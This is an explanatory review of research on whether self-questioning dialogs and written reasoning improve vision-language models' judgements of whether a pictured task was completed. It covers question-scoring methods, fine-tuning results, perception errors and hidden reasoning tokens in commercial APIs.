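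Part of the rise in confidence may come from the stopping rules, which end a dialog as soon as the verdict becomes extreme, before another question can make it less so. Still, for someone using an assistant, lower accuracy with higher confidence is worse than lower accuracy alone, because the confidence score would be less useful for spotting verdicts that may be wrong. Storks and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's high confidence is not necessarily an advantage, but elsewhere they treat more confident decisions as a benefit of better questions.

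### Scoring the questions and answers

To find out whether better questions would help, Storks and colleagues scored questions automatically with a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text follows from another or contradicts it. They used a version of the language model BART that other researchers had trained further on a large collection of sentence pairs.

The vision-language model's language component first rewrites each question and answer as a statement. "Is there a cloth in the image?" with the answer "Yes" becomes "There is a cloth in the image." BART then receives all the statements so far and scores whether the claim that the person has successfully carried out the instruction follows from them or contradicts them. Storks and colleagues normalised these two scores to get a probability of success, *p*. BART never receives the photograph, so it can estimate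 what the answers would imply if they were true, but it can't check them.

The relevance of a new question is the difference that its answer could make:

relevance = |*p*(if "Yes") − *p*(if "No")|.

Both probabilities also take the earlier questions and answers into account, so a question that repeats old ground should score low.

The informativeness of an answer depends on how close it brings *p* to certainty:

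informativeness = 1 − H(*p*), where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Informativeness is 0 bits when *p* is 0.5 and 1 bit when *p* is 0 or 1. For evaluation, Storks and colleagues made it negative if thresholding *p* at 0.5 gave the wrong verdict.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two measures differ. Suppose that for "Is the cloth folded?", *p* would be 0.90 after a "Yes" and 0.10 after a "No". The relevance is 0.80, and either answer has an informativeness of 0.53 if it points to the correct verdict. For "Is there a cloth in the image?", suppose *p* would be 0.50 after a "Yes" and 0.05 after a "No". The relevance is lower, at 0.45. A "Yes" has an informativeness of 0 because the cloth could be folded or not, but a "No" that points to the correct verdict has an informativeness of 0.71 because it leaves little doubt.

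LLaVA produced a real case of this kind for the instruction "Fold the cut piece of cloth". Its question was whether the person was working on a piece of cloth, its answer was "No", and its verdict that the task was not done was correct. The question scored low on relevance, while the answer scored fairly high on informativeness. This seems a good rationale, so a low relevance score doesn't always mean a bad question.

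For each dialog, Storks and colleagues report the average relevance, as a percentage, and the highest informativeness of any answer. One good answer can therefore give a dialog a high informativeness score even if a later answer is bad. They rate the mustard dialog high on both, presumably because the answer about the countertop was enough to earn the informativeness score. The measure ignores "Unsure" answers.

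The researchers also compared the scores with human ratings. Five people each rated ten questions for relevance on a scale from 1 to 5, and five people each rated ten sets of questions and answers for informativeness. The raters had to imagine that they couldn't see after eye surgery and were asking a friend on a video call whether they had finished a familiar task. Each rater was either an author other than the first author or a peer of the authors.

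The rank correlation between the ratings and the automatic scores was 0.55 for relevance and 0.33 for informativeness, where 1 would mean that both put the items in the same order. These figures are rough because there were only 50 ratings each, and the true correlation for informativeness could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.55. Multiplying informativeness by relevance raised its correlation with the ratings to 0.50, so Storks and colleagues used that product to choose questions.

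### Choosing better questions

Their selection method scores each candidate question by multiplying its relevance by the higher of its two possible informativeness values, one for "Yes" and one for "No". It then adds the highest-scoring question to the dialog. The method doesn't need the correct verdict, so a working assistant could use it too.

Selecting among candidate questions helps little if they are all poor, so Storks and colleagues also wrote three questions for each of 20 instructions from the training data. For "Fold the right edge of the wrapper", the questions are whether there is a wrapper in the image, whether it is completely flat and whether its right edge is folded. A second prompt contains these examples and the model's own last two questions, and yields up to four extra candidates per round.

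They tested each change alone and both together on the three smaller models:

| Model | Verdict alone | Plain self-dialog | With example questions | With selection by score | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 62.2% | 63.5% | 65.2% | 64.6% | 66.6% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 66.1% | 60.7% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 64.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 60.2% | 61.7% |

With both changes, InstructBLIP and LLaVA scored 4.4 and 1.7 points higher than with a verdict alone. Llama 3 remained 2.9 points below its verdict-only score, although the average relevance of its questions had risen from 16.5% to 52.5% and its informativeness from 0.275 to 0.436 bits. Better rationale scores therefore didn't guarantee better verdicts.

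The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Compared with the plain self-dialog, the two changes together raised LLaVA's score by 7.1 points on the test images but only 2.4 on the validation images. Llama 3 gained 0.7 points on the test images and 4.0 on the validation images. The test scores alone are therefore not enough to conclude that good questions help LLaVA much more than Llama 3.

Storks and colleagues didn't try either change on GPT-4o, which had lost the most, at 13.8 points. They cite the limits of working with a closed model through an API. But they could have put the example questions, which are ordinary text, in GPT-4o's prompt. Whether better questions would have recovered the lost points is unknown.

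### Did the scores pick the right questions?

For LLaVA, each change alone added about a point, but together they added seven. The new candidate questions probably did little on their own because few of them got into the dialog without a different selection rule. When the software used the most likely candidate, only 9.0% of LLaVA's questions on the validation images came from the prompt with human-written examples. The share was 5.2% for Llama 3 and 25.7% for InstructBLIP, which gained the most from the examples alone.

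To test whether that rule had to involve relevance and informativeness, Storks and colleagues ran a control experiment that replaced it with a simple rule favouring questions with diverse meanings. With the example questions, LLaVA then reached 67.1% on the test images, only 0.7 points below its score with the original rule, although its average relevance fell from 75.5% to 39.8%. Without the example questions, it reached 62.9% with the diversity rule and 61.4% with selection by score.

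For LLaVA, most of the improvement seems to come from combining the human-written examples with almost any rule that lets them be used. High relevance contributed little. The relevance scores were more useful for Llama 3, which, with example questions, reached 61.7% using the scores and 59.6% using diversity. Both results were below the 64.6% it reached with a verdict alone.

### Training LLaVA to ask more relevant questions

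Selecting among candidates does not change what the model tends to generate. In a further experiment, Storks and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train LLaVA to write higher-scoring questions. This method takes pairs of outputs and makes the preferred one more likely.

They built the pairs by running LLaVA on 10,000 training images, using both the example questions and selection by score. In each round, the highest-scoring candidate was the preferred question, and a candidate from the bottom half was the rejected one. The training produced a small add-on that was active only while LLaVA wrote questions. LLaVA answered the questions and gave the verdict without the add-on.

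LLaVA's average relevance, which the training rewarded, rose from 75.5% to 95.0% when selection and example questions were also used. But accuracy fell from 67.8% to 64.2%, and informativeness fell from 0.464 to 0.304 bits. Without either aid, training raised accuracy from 60.7% to 62.2% and cut the average number of questions from 3.25 to 2.33. The 64.2% was the highest accuracy of the four versions in the main fine-tuning experiment, but it was still below the 66.1% LLaVA scored with a verdict alone.

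Storks and colleagues suspect that the most relevant questions are too hard to answer. For an instruction about putting soil around a tomato seedling, one question was "Is the soil placed around the seedling with the trowel in the person's hand?" The right answer would almost settle the verdict, but it depends on the soil, the seedling, the trowel and the hand together. A wrong answer is also more likely to lead to a wrong verdict than it would be for a less relevant question. The human-written questions average only 53.2% relevance when scored individually, partly because many just ask whether an object is there.

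A follow-up experiment partly supports this explanation. Storks and colleagues changed the search for questions to favour shorter ones, both when building the training pairs and when testing. One resulting version, which used the example questions but not selection by score, reached 67.0% accuracy, the highest of any fine-tuned version. It asked more questions, 4.05 on average, and their average relevance of 56.4% was the lowest of any fine-tuned version. The three other versions with shorter questions scored between 61.7% and 63.1%, so favouring shorter questions was not enough on its own to reach 67.0%.

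Researchers have since tried training models to question themselves on other visual tasks. *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that breaks a question about an image into sub-questions. On 500 items from A-OKVQA, a test of questions about everyday pictures, it correctly answered 69 that the base model had got wrong and failed on 42 that the base model had got right. The net gain was 27 items, or 5.4 percentage points. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the sub-questions from that of the training. The trained model did better at counting and identifying materials, but worse at naming colours and activities, which the base model could already do in one step.

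### The time it takes

Storks and colleagues timed several versions of LLaVA on the validation images, processing one image at a time as a real assistant would. The accuracies here are from the test images.

| Version of LLaVA | Seconds per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-dialog | 11.1 | 60.7% |
| Selection by score | 30.5 | 61.4% |
| Selection by score and example questions | 61.3 | 67.8% |
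| Fine-tuned, plain self-dialog | 7.7 | 62.2% |
| Fine-tuned, with selection and example questions | 28.2 | 64.2% |

A round of the plain self-dialog took about 3.3 seconds. Selecting by score is slower because the software rewrites every candidate as a statement and runs BART on it, and the example questions require a second prompt and more candidates. Fine-tuning saved time mainly by shortening the dialogs.

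Storks and colleagues don't report how long a verdict alone takes, but it must be much faster, since the model only has to score the next token once. LLaVA's most accurate version beat its verdict-only score by 1.7 points, or about one extra correct verdict in every 59 images, which take about an hour to process at 61.3 seconds each.

The dialog takes too long to check a live video frame by frame. Storks and colleagues expect an assistant to run it once at the end of a step, such as when a cook asks what to do next. Even then, most cooks would find a minute's wait too long. In early trials, Storks and colleagues tried writing the questions once and answering them over a series of frames. The fixed questions couldn't be adapted to earlier answers, and the answers varied too much between frames to combine easily.

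## Why a rationale can lower or raise accuracy

A rationale can raise accuracy by stating visible details that the model would otherwise have missed or given too little weight. It can lower accuracy if it describes the image incorrectly, or if the model gives the details it mentions too much weight.

To diagnose LLaVA's errors, Storks and colleagues plotted its test results by the relevance of its questions, the informativeness of its answers and the size of the error in its final probability. The eight dialogs they published from different parts of the plot show errors LLaVA can make, but not how often it makes them.

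### Questions that miss the point

For the instruction "Tighten the screw", LLaVA generated questions about whether the person was wearing various kinds of protective gear. The person wasn't, and LLaVA gave the verdict "mistake", although the photograph showed a success. Its answers may all have been true, but they were irrelevant to whether the screw had been tightened.

An irrelevant question doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict. For "Paint the stone", LLaVA asked whether the person was wearing a shirt and was unsure of the answer. It still gave the verdict "mistake", which was right because the person was painting a piece of wood moulding. The input for the final verdict includes the photograph, so the model can judge correctly even when the dialog doesn't help.

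Li and colleagues found that even irrelevant text can change a verdict. A run of "No" answers might also make a final "No" more likely, whatever the questions were about, though Storks and colleagues didn't test this.

For LLaVA, irrelevant questions were probably not the main problem. Selection by score raised the average relevance of its questions from 40.3% to 66.5%, but accuracy rose by less than a point. As Storks and colleagues added example questions and then fine-tuning, dialogs that were both irrelevant and uninformative almost disappeared from the plots, but many wrong verdicts remained.

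### Objects invented or overlooked

A good question is useful only if the model answers it correctly. For "Put the bottle in the cabinet", LLaVA answered that there was a bottle in the cabinet and judged the task "completed", but the photograph showed neither a bottle nor a cabinet. LLaVA also made the opposite error, judging a completed task incomplete because it overlooked the trowel in the bin.

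A model that reports objects that aren't in the image tends to approve mistakes, and one that overlooks objects that are there tends to reject successes. Moving the mistake threshold can't correct a model that does both.

Poor images may make this worse. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, a 2026 study of medical images, blurred the images by increasing amounts and tested two models with about eight billion parameters each. Accuracy fell sharply when the models wrote out their reasoning and more gradually when they answered directly. A model that describes a blurred image has to state details it can barely detect, and then bases its reasoning on them. However, direct answers also lost less accuracy when the study removed the image, so part of their advantage came from guessing from the text of the question. Such guessing should help little on Ego4D-PMD, where the same instruction can come with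 a success or a mistake.

Longer rationales also give a model more chances to go wrong. Luo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Drifts*, describe this with a simple formula. If each step has a probability ε of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the probability that all *T* steps are right is

(1 − ε)^*T* ≈ 1 − *T*ε when *T*ε is small.

If each step has a 5% error rate, ten steps are all correct about 60% of the time, and two steps about 90%. Assuming that any error makes the verdict wrong is pessimistic for a self-dialog, because a wrong answer about whether the person is wearing a shirt may not affect the verdict, and a later answer can make up for an earlier mistake.

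### Contradictions and too much trust in the text

In the mustard dialog, LLaVA's answers located the bottle both on the countertop and on the floor. A person who noticed this would look at the photograph again, but the self-dialog has no step for withdrawing an answer. Its rules also ban the word "or", so the three smaller models couldn't generate a question about which of the two places was right, and the conflict can be resolved only in the final verdict.

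After writing a rationale, the model still has the photograph, but it may give the text too much weight. Luo and colleagues found many cases in which a model reasoned logically from details that weren't in the video it was shown. They call this "visual thinking drift". In their account, each new word depends more and more on the words before it, so the video's influence fades and a detail invented early on shapes everything that follows.

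Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Look Light, Think Heavy*. They divided models' written reasoning into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark two kinds of doubt. Doubts about the argument were most common around the middle, while doubts about what the image showed became steadily rarer as the reasoning went on. In the one model they examined more closely, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, attention moved away from the image and towards the text the model had written. That alone doesn't prove the model neglected the image, since it might already have extracted what it needed.

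In one example, GPT-4o had to find the number missing from a hexagon. It correctly gave 3 when asked for a direct answer. When it reasoned first, it tried several sums and averages, arrived at 6, and then gave 8 as its final answer.

Training results give some support to the idea that text with no basis in the image causes errors. Luo and colleagues gave a model an extra reward during training when it answered correctly and its reasoning referred to accurate visual details. The trained model scored an average of 4.0 percentage points higher than its base model across ten video benchmarks.

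### What a weak answer does to a better judge

A simple example shows how much accuracy depends on the weight given to the text. Suppose a judge who looks at the photograph and answers directly is right 66% of the time. Before giving a final verdict, the judge also answers the question "Is the cloth folded?" and is right 60% of the time. Suppose too that each answer is equally reliable whether the task succeeded or failed, and that their errors are independent.

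If the final verdict always follows the answer, it is right 60 times in 100, six fewer than the direct judgement. It loses the 26.4 cases in which only the direct judgement was right (0.66 × 0.40) and gains the 20.4 in which only the answer was right (0.34 × 0.60).

A judge who properly weighs the direct judgement and the answer keeps the direct judgement whenever they disagree, because it is more reliable. Accuracy therefore stays at 66%. The answer still helps the judge decide how far to trust the verdict, which is right 74% of the time when the two agree and 56% of the time when they disagree.

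If the answer is right 80 times in 100, the judge should follow it instead, and accuracy rises to 80%.

The answer that is right only 60% of the time can still raise accuracy if the judge can identify the hard photographs. Suppose direct judgement is right 80% of the time on the easy half of the photographs and 52% on the hard half, for an average of 66%. Using the 60% answer only on the hard half raises accuracy there from 52% to 60%, and overall accuracy from 66% to 70%.

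In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same model processes the same photograph both times. In the extreme case, the answer only repeats the direct judgement. If the model still treats it as independent evidence of equal strength, its confidence rises from 66% to 79% with no change in accuracy. This could be one reason the models are more confident after a self-dialog.

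The figures of 66% and 60% happen to be close to LLaVA's accuracy with a verdict alone and after a self-dialog, but that doesn't show that LLaVA simply follows its own answers. Storks and colleagues had no correct answers to compare with LLaVA's, so nobody knows how often it was right about the cloth, the trowel or the mustard.

### When the format causes the loss

A model can also lose points by handling the required format badly. Luo and colleagues tried to include LLaVA-OneVision in their comparison, but it didn't write out any reasoning when told to. In the self-dialog of Storks and colleagues, the models occasionally failed to produce any question that met the rules. The software then dropped the rules, so the resulting question might not be a yes-no question.

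*ISO-Bench* (Sadana, Lal and Zhou, 2025) is the clearest case and, among available comparisons that change only the prompt, the closest match to the cloth task. A model receives one frame from an instructional video and a few written steps from the same plan, and must say whether the step in the picture has to come before or after them. About half of the 764 items have the answer "yes". One prompt asks for only "YES" or "NO", and the other asks for a short explanation before the answer.

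The table gives each model's balanced accuracy, with a missing verdict counted as wrong.

| Model | Verdict alone | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 50% | 51% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 51% | 50% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 52% | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 50% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55% | 31% |

Sadana and colleagues conclude that explanations help some models slightly and noticeably hurt others, which they attribute to weak reasoning skills. But weak reasoning may not explain why Qwen2.5-VL scored only 31% with explanations, far below the 50% it could get by guessing. Its published results for "yes" and "no" items are consistent only if about four in ten of its responses contained no usable verdict. The explanation and verdict had to fit within 120 tokens, so Qwen2.5-VL may often have reached the limit before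 giving a verdict. By that estimate, the verdicts it did give were right about 54% of the time, almost the same as without an explanation.

The same calculation explains Claude's gain in accuracy. Nearly one in five of its direct responses seems to have lacked a usable verdict, and when it gave one, it was right about 56% of the time with or without a rationale. Llama's drop in accuracy also comes from missing verdicts. Apart from these format problems, rationales had little effect on the accuracy of any of the eight models.

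Asking for an explanation changed which answer some models favoured. When asked for a verdict alone, LLaVA answered "yes" to nearly everything and Llama answered "no" to nearly everything. With an explanation, LLaVA's answers became fairly balanced and Llama mostly answered "yes". LLaVA's accuracy stayed at about 50% in both cases, so an explanation can greatly change how often a model answers "yes" without making it better at telling finished tasks from unfinished ones.

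Sadana and colleagues also read 100 explanations that had led GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 to wrong answers. In 62%, the model had misunderstood how the steps depended on each other. Only 8% involved a misidentified item. In another 14%, the model treated an action still in progress as finished, which would be a serious problem for judging whether a cloth is folded.

### Splitting the judgement into visible facts

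A rationale can help by replacing one hard question with several easier ones. For example, to judge whether cut cherry tomatoes have been added to a bowl, Storks and colleagues suggest asking whether there are tomatoes in the bowl and whether any are outside it. Each question is about something visible, and the two answers together are much better evidence of whether the task is done than either is alone.

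Ozsoy and colleagues used a similar approach for their recipe videos. Their system, ZeProM, also gives the model a numbered list of the recipe's steps. The model divides the video into short actions, describes each one and matches it to a step. The prompt includes instructions to compare details such as the location, object and tool (a knife or a spoon, for instance). If any important detail differs, the model should mark the action as an error and explain why.

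To test whether dividing up the video helped, they ran a version that looked for errors directly. These are the results on EgoPER, a set of first-person videos of five recipes:

| Version | Error detection accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors only | 79.2 | 32.8 |
| Actions first, then errors | 84.1 | 41.0 |

F1 combines the share of real errors the model detects with the share of its detections that are correct. Here, a detection counts as correct only if it overlaps sufficiently in time with an annotated error.

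This is good evidence that intermediate work can help, but it only partly applies to a photograph. A video has many actions to keep apart, and some of the improvement may come from finding where each one starts and ends, which a single image of a cloth doesn't require. The models also ran on their default settings, which may have included hidden thinking in both versions.

The form of the instructions also affected accuracy. Ozsoy and colleagues tried two ways of adding the dependencies between steps to the instructions, and error detection accuracy fell from 84.1 to 82.5 with one and 81.4 with the other. They think the extra structure lets an early mistake in matching an action spread to later actions. Splitting the task didn't prevent perception errors either. In one video, the model mistook raisins for coffee and a knife for a spoon.

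In *EgoPlan-Bench2* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an older model, GPT-4V, chose a person's next action from Ego4D video. Its performance improved by 10.24% with a new procedure that included a list of the actions so far, boxes around important objects and several rounds of decisions. Short, exact lists of actions helped more than general descriptions of the scene. The procedure also gave the model information in a more useful form, so the improvement doesn't show that asking for reasoning is enough.

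### Spending more computation

A model does a fixed amount of processing for each token, so writing more text before the verdict gives it more computation. Ozsoy and colleagues suggest this as a reason for ZeProM's gain. Their comparison can't separate the effect of extra computation from that of splitting the task, because the version that described the actions also wrote more text. A control in which the model wrote equally long but irrelevant text could help separate the two.

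Another way to use extra computation is to repeat the attempt. Ozsoy and colleagues ran ZeProM several times with some randomness and estimated the probability that an action was an error from the share of runs that marked it as one. Error detection accuracy rose from 84.1 to 86.7 with five samples and was 86.1 with ten. The AUROC, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 60.8 to 65.5 with five samples and to 66.9 with ten, so the probabilities also became better at ranking errors above correct actions.

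Luo and colleagues likewise found that a majority vote over 20 reasoned responses was significantly more accurate than a single one. Voting can cancel out random errors, but not an error that the model makes every time, such as failing to detect a tiny trowel. It is also slow, since twenty of LLaVA's plain self-dialogs, run one after another, would take nearly four minutes per photograph.

### Which visual tasks gain and which lose

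By 2024 there was evidence that chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in writing before it answers, didn't help on every task. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that its benefits were mainly in mathematics and symbolic reasoning. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) looked at tasks on which deliberation makes people worse, including recognising faces, and found that chain-of-thought prompting often made models worse too.

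Jin and colleagues made the broadest comparison for images. They tested 14 models that had no special training in long reasoning on 12 kinds of task, most with 200 items. They compared a prompt that asked for a direct answer with one that asked for reasoning first. The table gives the average changes they report.

| Kind of task | Change with written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6.1% |
| Comparing several images | +4.9% |
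| Science | +2.9% |
| Questions that need general knowledge | −3.3% |
| Locating an object in the image | −4.6% |
| Counting objects | −4.8% |

On logic puzzles and algorithmic problems, larger models tended to gain and smaller ones to lose.

Two examples suggest why a rationale helps on some problems and not others. In a geometry problem, Qwen2.5-VL had to find *x* from several angles on a straight line. It was wrong when it answered directly but right when it wrote out the equation. The difficult part was the arithmetic, and writing helps with that. In a counting problem, a smaller version of Qwen2.5-VL listed seven objects and answered "7", but there were nine. Listing the objects couldn't help the model count the ones it hadn't perceived.

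Written reasoning lowered accuracy on visual questions in other comparisons too, though some losses were very small. In *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), it lowered accuracy on chart questions from 83.4% to 79.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 86.3% to 82.3% for InternVL3.5. On pictures of simple geometric objects, the losses were about half a percentage point or less. *Learning to Group and Order* (2026) compared the prompts "Answer with the option letter directly" and "Think step by step before answering" on tests with images, 3D scenes and video. Two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL did clearly worse with the second prompt, and the smaller one lost more accuracy.

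For video, Luo and colleagues found that written reasoning often lowered the scores of three open models across ten benchmarks. Within one benchmark, it hurt quick judgements, such as whether the scene had changed, but helped with counting movements or actions. A written tally may be more useful for actions that happen one after another than for objects that are all visible at once in one picture, which could explain why Jin and colleagues found losses on counting.

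Whether a rationale helps seems to depend on whether the difficulty lies in perceiving something or in combining several things. *From Perception to Integration* (Xu, Tiwari and Zhang, 2026) tested this with pairs of images that differed only in the detail needed for the answer. Four models could make single judgements about features, number, position or partly hidden shapes without written reasoning. They did worse when one question combined these judgements, and on those questions they reached the answer during the reasoning, often well before they stopped writing.

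By this standard, a rationale should help little with "Fold the cloth" if the cloth is in plain view, because the verdict depends mostly on one visible state. It could help more with the instruction about the tomato seedling, which combines several objects and relations, provided that the model can perceive each part. Storks and colleagues could test this by comparing short and long instructions in their existing results, but they don't report such a comparison.

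### What could explain GPT-4o's drop

GPT-4o lost 13.8 points with the self-dialog, but written reasoning had much smaller effects on it in other tests. It gained about two points on ISO-Bench. In *Decomposing Complex Visual Comprehension into Atomic Visual Skills for Vision Language Models* (2025), it gained 2% overall on basic visual skills, although it got worse at reading text, judging length and recognising symbols. The tasks differ, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the loss came from something about the self-dialog and not simply from writing before answering.

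Irrelevant questions are unlikely to have caused the drop in accuracy. GPT-4o's questions had an average relevance of 54.0%, compared with 40.3% for LLaVA and about 17% for InstructBLIP and Llama 3 in the plain self-dialog. Contradictions also seem unlikely to explain most of the drop, because GPT-4o asked fewer than two questions per image on average.

Wrong answers may better explain GPT-4o's loss of accuracy. GPT-4o had the lowest informativeness of the four models, at 0.220 bits, and this score falls when the answers point to the wrong verdict. The low score is only weak evidence, though, because InstructBLIP scored almost the same, at 0.224 bits, without losing accuracy on the test images. GPT-4o's score may also be low for other reasons. Its short dialogs gave it fewer chances to produce one highly informative answer, and on the validation images it failed to rewrite 103 candidate questions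 as statements, so the scoring model received the raw questions and answers instead.

Wrong answers in the dialog could lower GPT-4o's accuracy from 69.2% (verdict only) to 55.4% only if GPT-4o relied on the dialog heavily, or if the dialog was systematically misleading on the images where GPT-4o followed it. Suppose verdicts based on the dialog were right half the time, and GPT-4o kept its 69.2% accuracy on the other images. It would then have had to follow the dialog on about 72% of the images, and on even more if the dialog was somewhat better than chance.

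The format may have contributed too. The researchers added "(yes/no)" to each question, and if the API listed neither "Yes" nor "No" among the likely tokens, the answer became "Unsure". GPT-4o also had to write its questions without the photograph and answer them without the instruction. In an ordinary explanation, it would have had both throughout.

Storks and colleagues didn't test these possibilities separately for GPT-4o. One test would replace its answers with ones checked by people. If accuracy recovered, wrong answers would be the main cause. Pairing each photograph with a dialog about a different photograph of the same task would show how much the verdict depends on the text. A third test would let GPT-4o describe the photograph in its own words before judging it. If accuracy stayed near 69%, the self-dialog format would be the cause of the drop, and an assistant could still explain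 its verdicts without losing as much accuracy.

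## Reasoning that happens without a written rationale

A one-word verdict doesn't show how the model reached it. A model that answers "No" about the cloth may first have written several hundred words of hidden thinking about the fabric, or "No" may have been its first token. In the second case, the model wrote no reasons, but its network still had to compute an answer from the image and the instruction, and in doing so it may have inferred that the cloth was lying flat.

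The verdict-only test of Storks and colleagues ruled out hidden thinking, but many current models don't allow such a test.

### Why a model may think unasked

Developers use the term "reasoning models" for models with hidden thinking. OpenAI says such a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of hidden "reasoning tokens" for one response. Customers pay for these tokens but don't receive the text. Telling the model to answer only yes or no shortens the visible answer, but the model can still generate a long hidden text first.

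The main control is a setting for reasoning effort. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" through "minimal", "low", "medium" and "high" to "xhigh" and "max", and each model supports only some of these. A higher setting leads to more thinking, but the amount also depends on how difficult the question is. Gemini models have similar levels, which Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes as relative guidelines, not guaranteed numbers of tokens.

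Only some models let a tester turn thinking off completely. The table draws on documentation from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and on Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers.

| Model | Can a tester turn hidden thinking off? |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 | Yes, with "none" (the default for GPT-5.1) |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | No |
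| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, with a thinking budget of 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Not reliably, because "minimal" may still allow some |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, at high effort or below |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Only thinking before the answer, with a special setting, at high effort or below |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 | No |

By default, GPT-5.1 answers a yes-or-no question without hidden reasoning, while GPT-5 reasons first at medium effort, so the same prompt can test the two models under different conditions.

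Comparing a prompt for a direct answer with a prompt for written reasoning can mislead if the model also reasons out of view. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on 13 sets of questions about spatial relations. GPT-5 averaged 69.65% when prompted for a direct answer and 69.00% when prompted for written reasoning. But GPT-5's reasoning has no "none" setting, so the model had almost certainly generated hidden thinking under both prompts. If so, the small difference measures the effect of asking for visible reasoning in addition to the hidden kind.

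Kancheti and colleagues also observed that GPT-5-mini's reasoning was much shorter than Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's, at about 350 characters compared with 3,600. They suggest that this brevity may keep the model from inventing details. However, OpenAI doesn't release the text of its models' reasoning tokens, so the 350 characters are probably only the visible part of the reasoning.

### How to confirm that thinking is off

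The best evidence of whether a model reasoned before giving its verdict is the number of thinking tokens in each response. OpenAI and Google both report this number, and it should be zero for every photograph in a true verdict-only test.

A model may have used thinking tokens even when the software reports no count of them. In *Gemini-3-flash-preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that setting the thinking budget to 0 had no effect. The user's outdated software library had no field for thinking tokens, and the user discovered the problem from the bill. A call that should have cost about a tenth of a cent had cost about five cents.

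Nor is it enough that no thinking text appears in the response. According to Docker, newer Claude models hide it by default.

An average count can also mislead, because some models decide for each question whether to think. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, says that Claude models in "adaptive" mode almost always think at high effort but may skip thinking on simpler problems at lower levels. A test of 2,000 photographs could therefore mix verdicts with and without hidden thinking. Comparing the two groups wouldn't isolate the effect of thinking, because the model would have skipped it on the easier photographs.

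OpenAI counts hidden thinking towards the limit on response length, so a model can run out of tokens before it writes a verdict. OpenAI recommends leaving at least 25,000 tokens when starting out. The 120-token limit in *ISO-Bench* probably prevented Qwen2.5-VL from giving a verdict in many cases, and it would leave many current models with no visible answer.

Testers who run the model on their own computers don't need this guesswork. They can read everything the model generates, or take the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" at the first token, as Storks and colleagues did.

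### What thinking does to visual judgements

Another test of prompted reasoning showed the same split between reasoning and perception that Jin and colleagues found. In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026) tested 13 models that follow instructions but don't think by default. They give detailed results for seven Qwen models. When told to think step by step, six of the seven improved on LogicVista, a test of logical reasoning with images, and six of the seven got worse on RealWorldQA, which tests spatial understanding. For instance, the score of the largest Qwen3-VL model in the study rose from 44.4% to 66.5% on LogicVista and fell from 77.3% to 74.6% on RealWorldQA.

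More reasoning could hurt performance much more. When Sammani and colleagues had the models revise their own answers repeatedly, the three Qwen2.5 models each lost 20 to 22 points on RealWorldQA.

Built-in thinking modes have had inconsistent effects on how well models solve image puzzles. In *VISUALPUZZLES*, Song, Ou and colleagues (2025) collected 1,168 puzzles that need little specialist knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48.3% without its thinking mode and 48.2% with it. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 45.0%, and a separate thinking version solved 42.2%. The median person solved 75.0%.

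Scores on some types of puzzle changed more than these overall scores, in both directions. On puzzles about analogies, the thinking version of Gemini scored 70.1% against 58.8% for the ordinary one, but on puzzles that involve following a procedure it scored 46.6% against 55.3%. Song and colleagues tried each model with a prompt for a direct answer and a prompt for written reasoning, and reported the better score, so a "non-thinking" result may come from a model that wrote out its reasoning.

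Thinking also doesn't necessarily correct a model that starts from the wrong point of view. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use "egocentric" for a tendency to report one's own view when asked about someone else's. Their test, FlipSet, shows a card with a few characters on it and a toy monkey on the far side, and the model has to choose what the monkey sees. Under the test's rules, "81" becomes "18". Guessing among the four options would give 25% accuracy, but 103 models averaged 9.0%, and about three-quarters of all answers repeated the camera's view. In sample reasoning texts, models often reasoned to the same wrong answer. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that written reasoning fails to reduce the bias and often strengthens it, though sample texts can only illustrate this effect, not measure its size.

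*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested 12 models with and without thinking on images of objects built from coloured blocks. With up to 1,024 tokens of thinking, accuracy rose by an average of 13.9 points on counting the distinct colours and 13.8 points on deciding whether an object would fit into a container, but fell on estimating the total number of blocks. The thinking runs also used prompts that split each task into steps, so these changes can't be attributed to the thinking mode alone.

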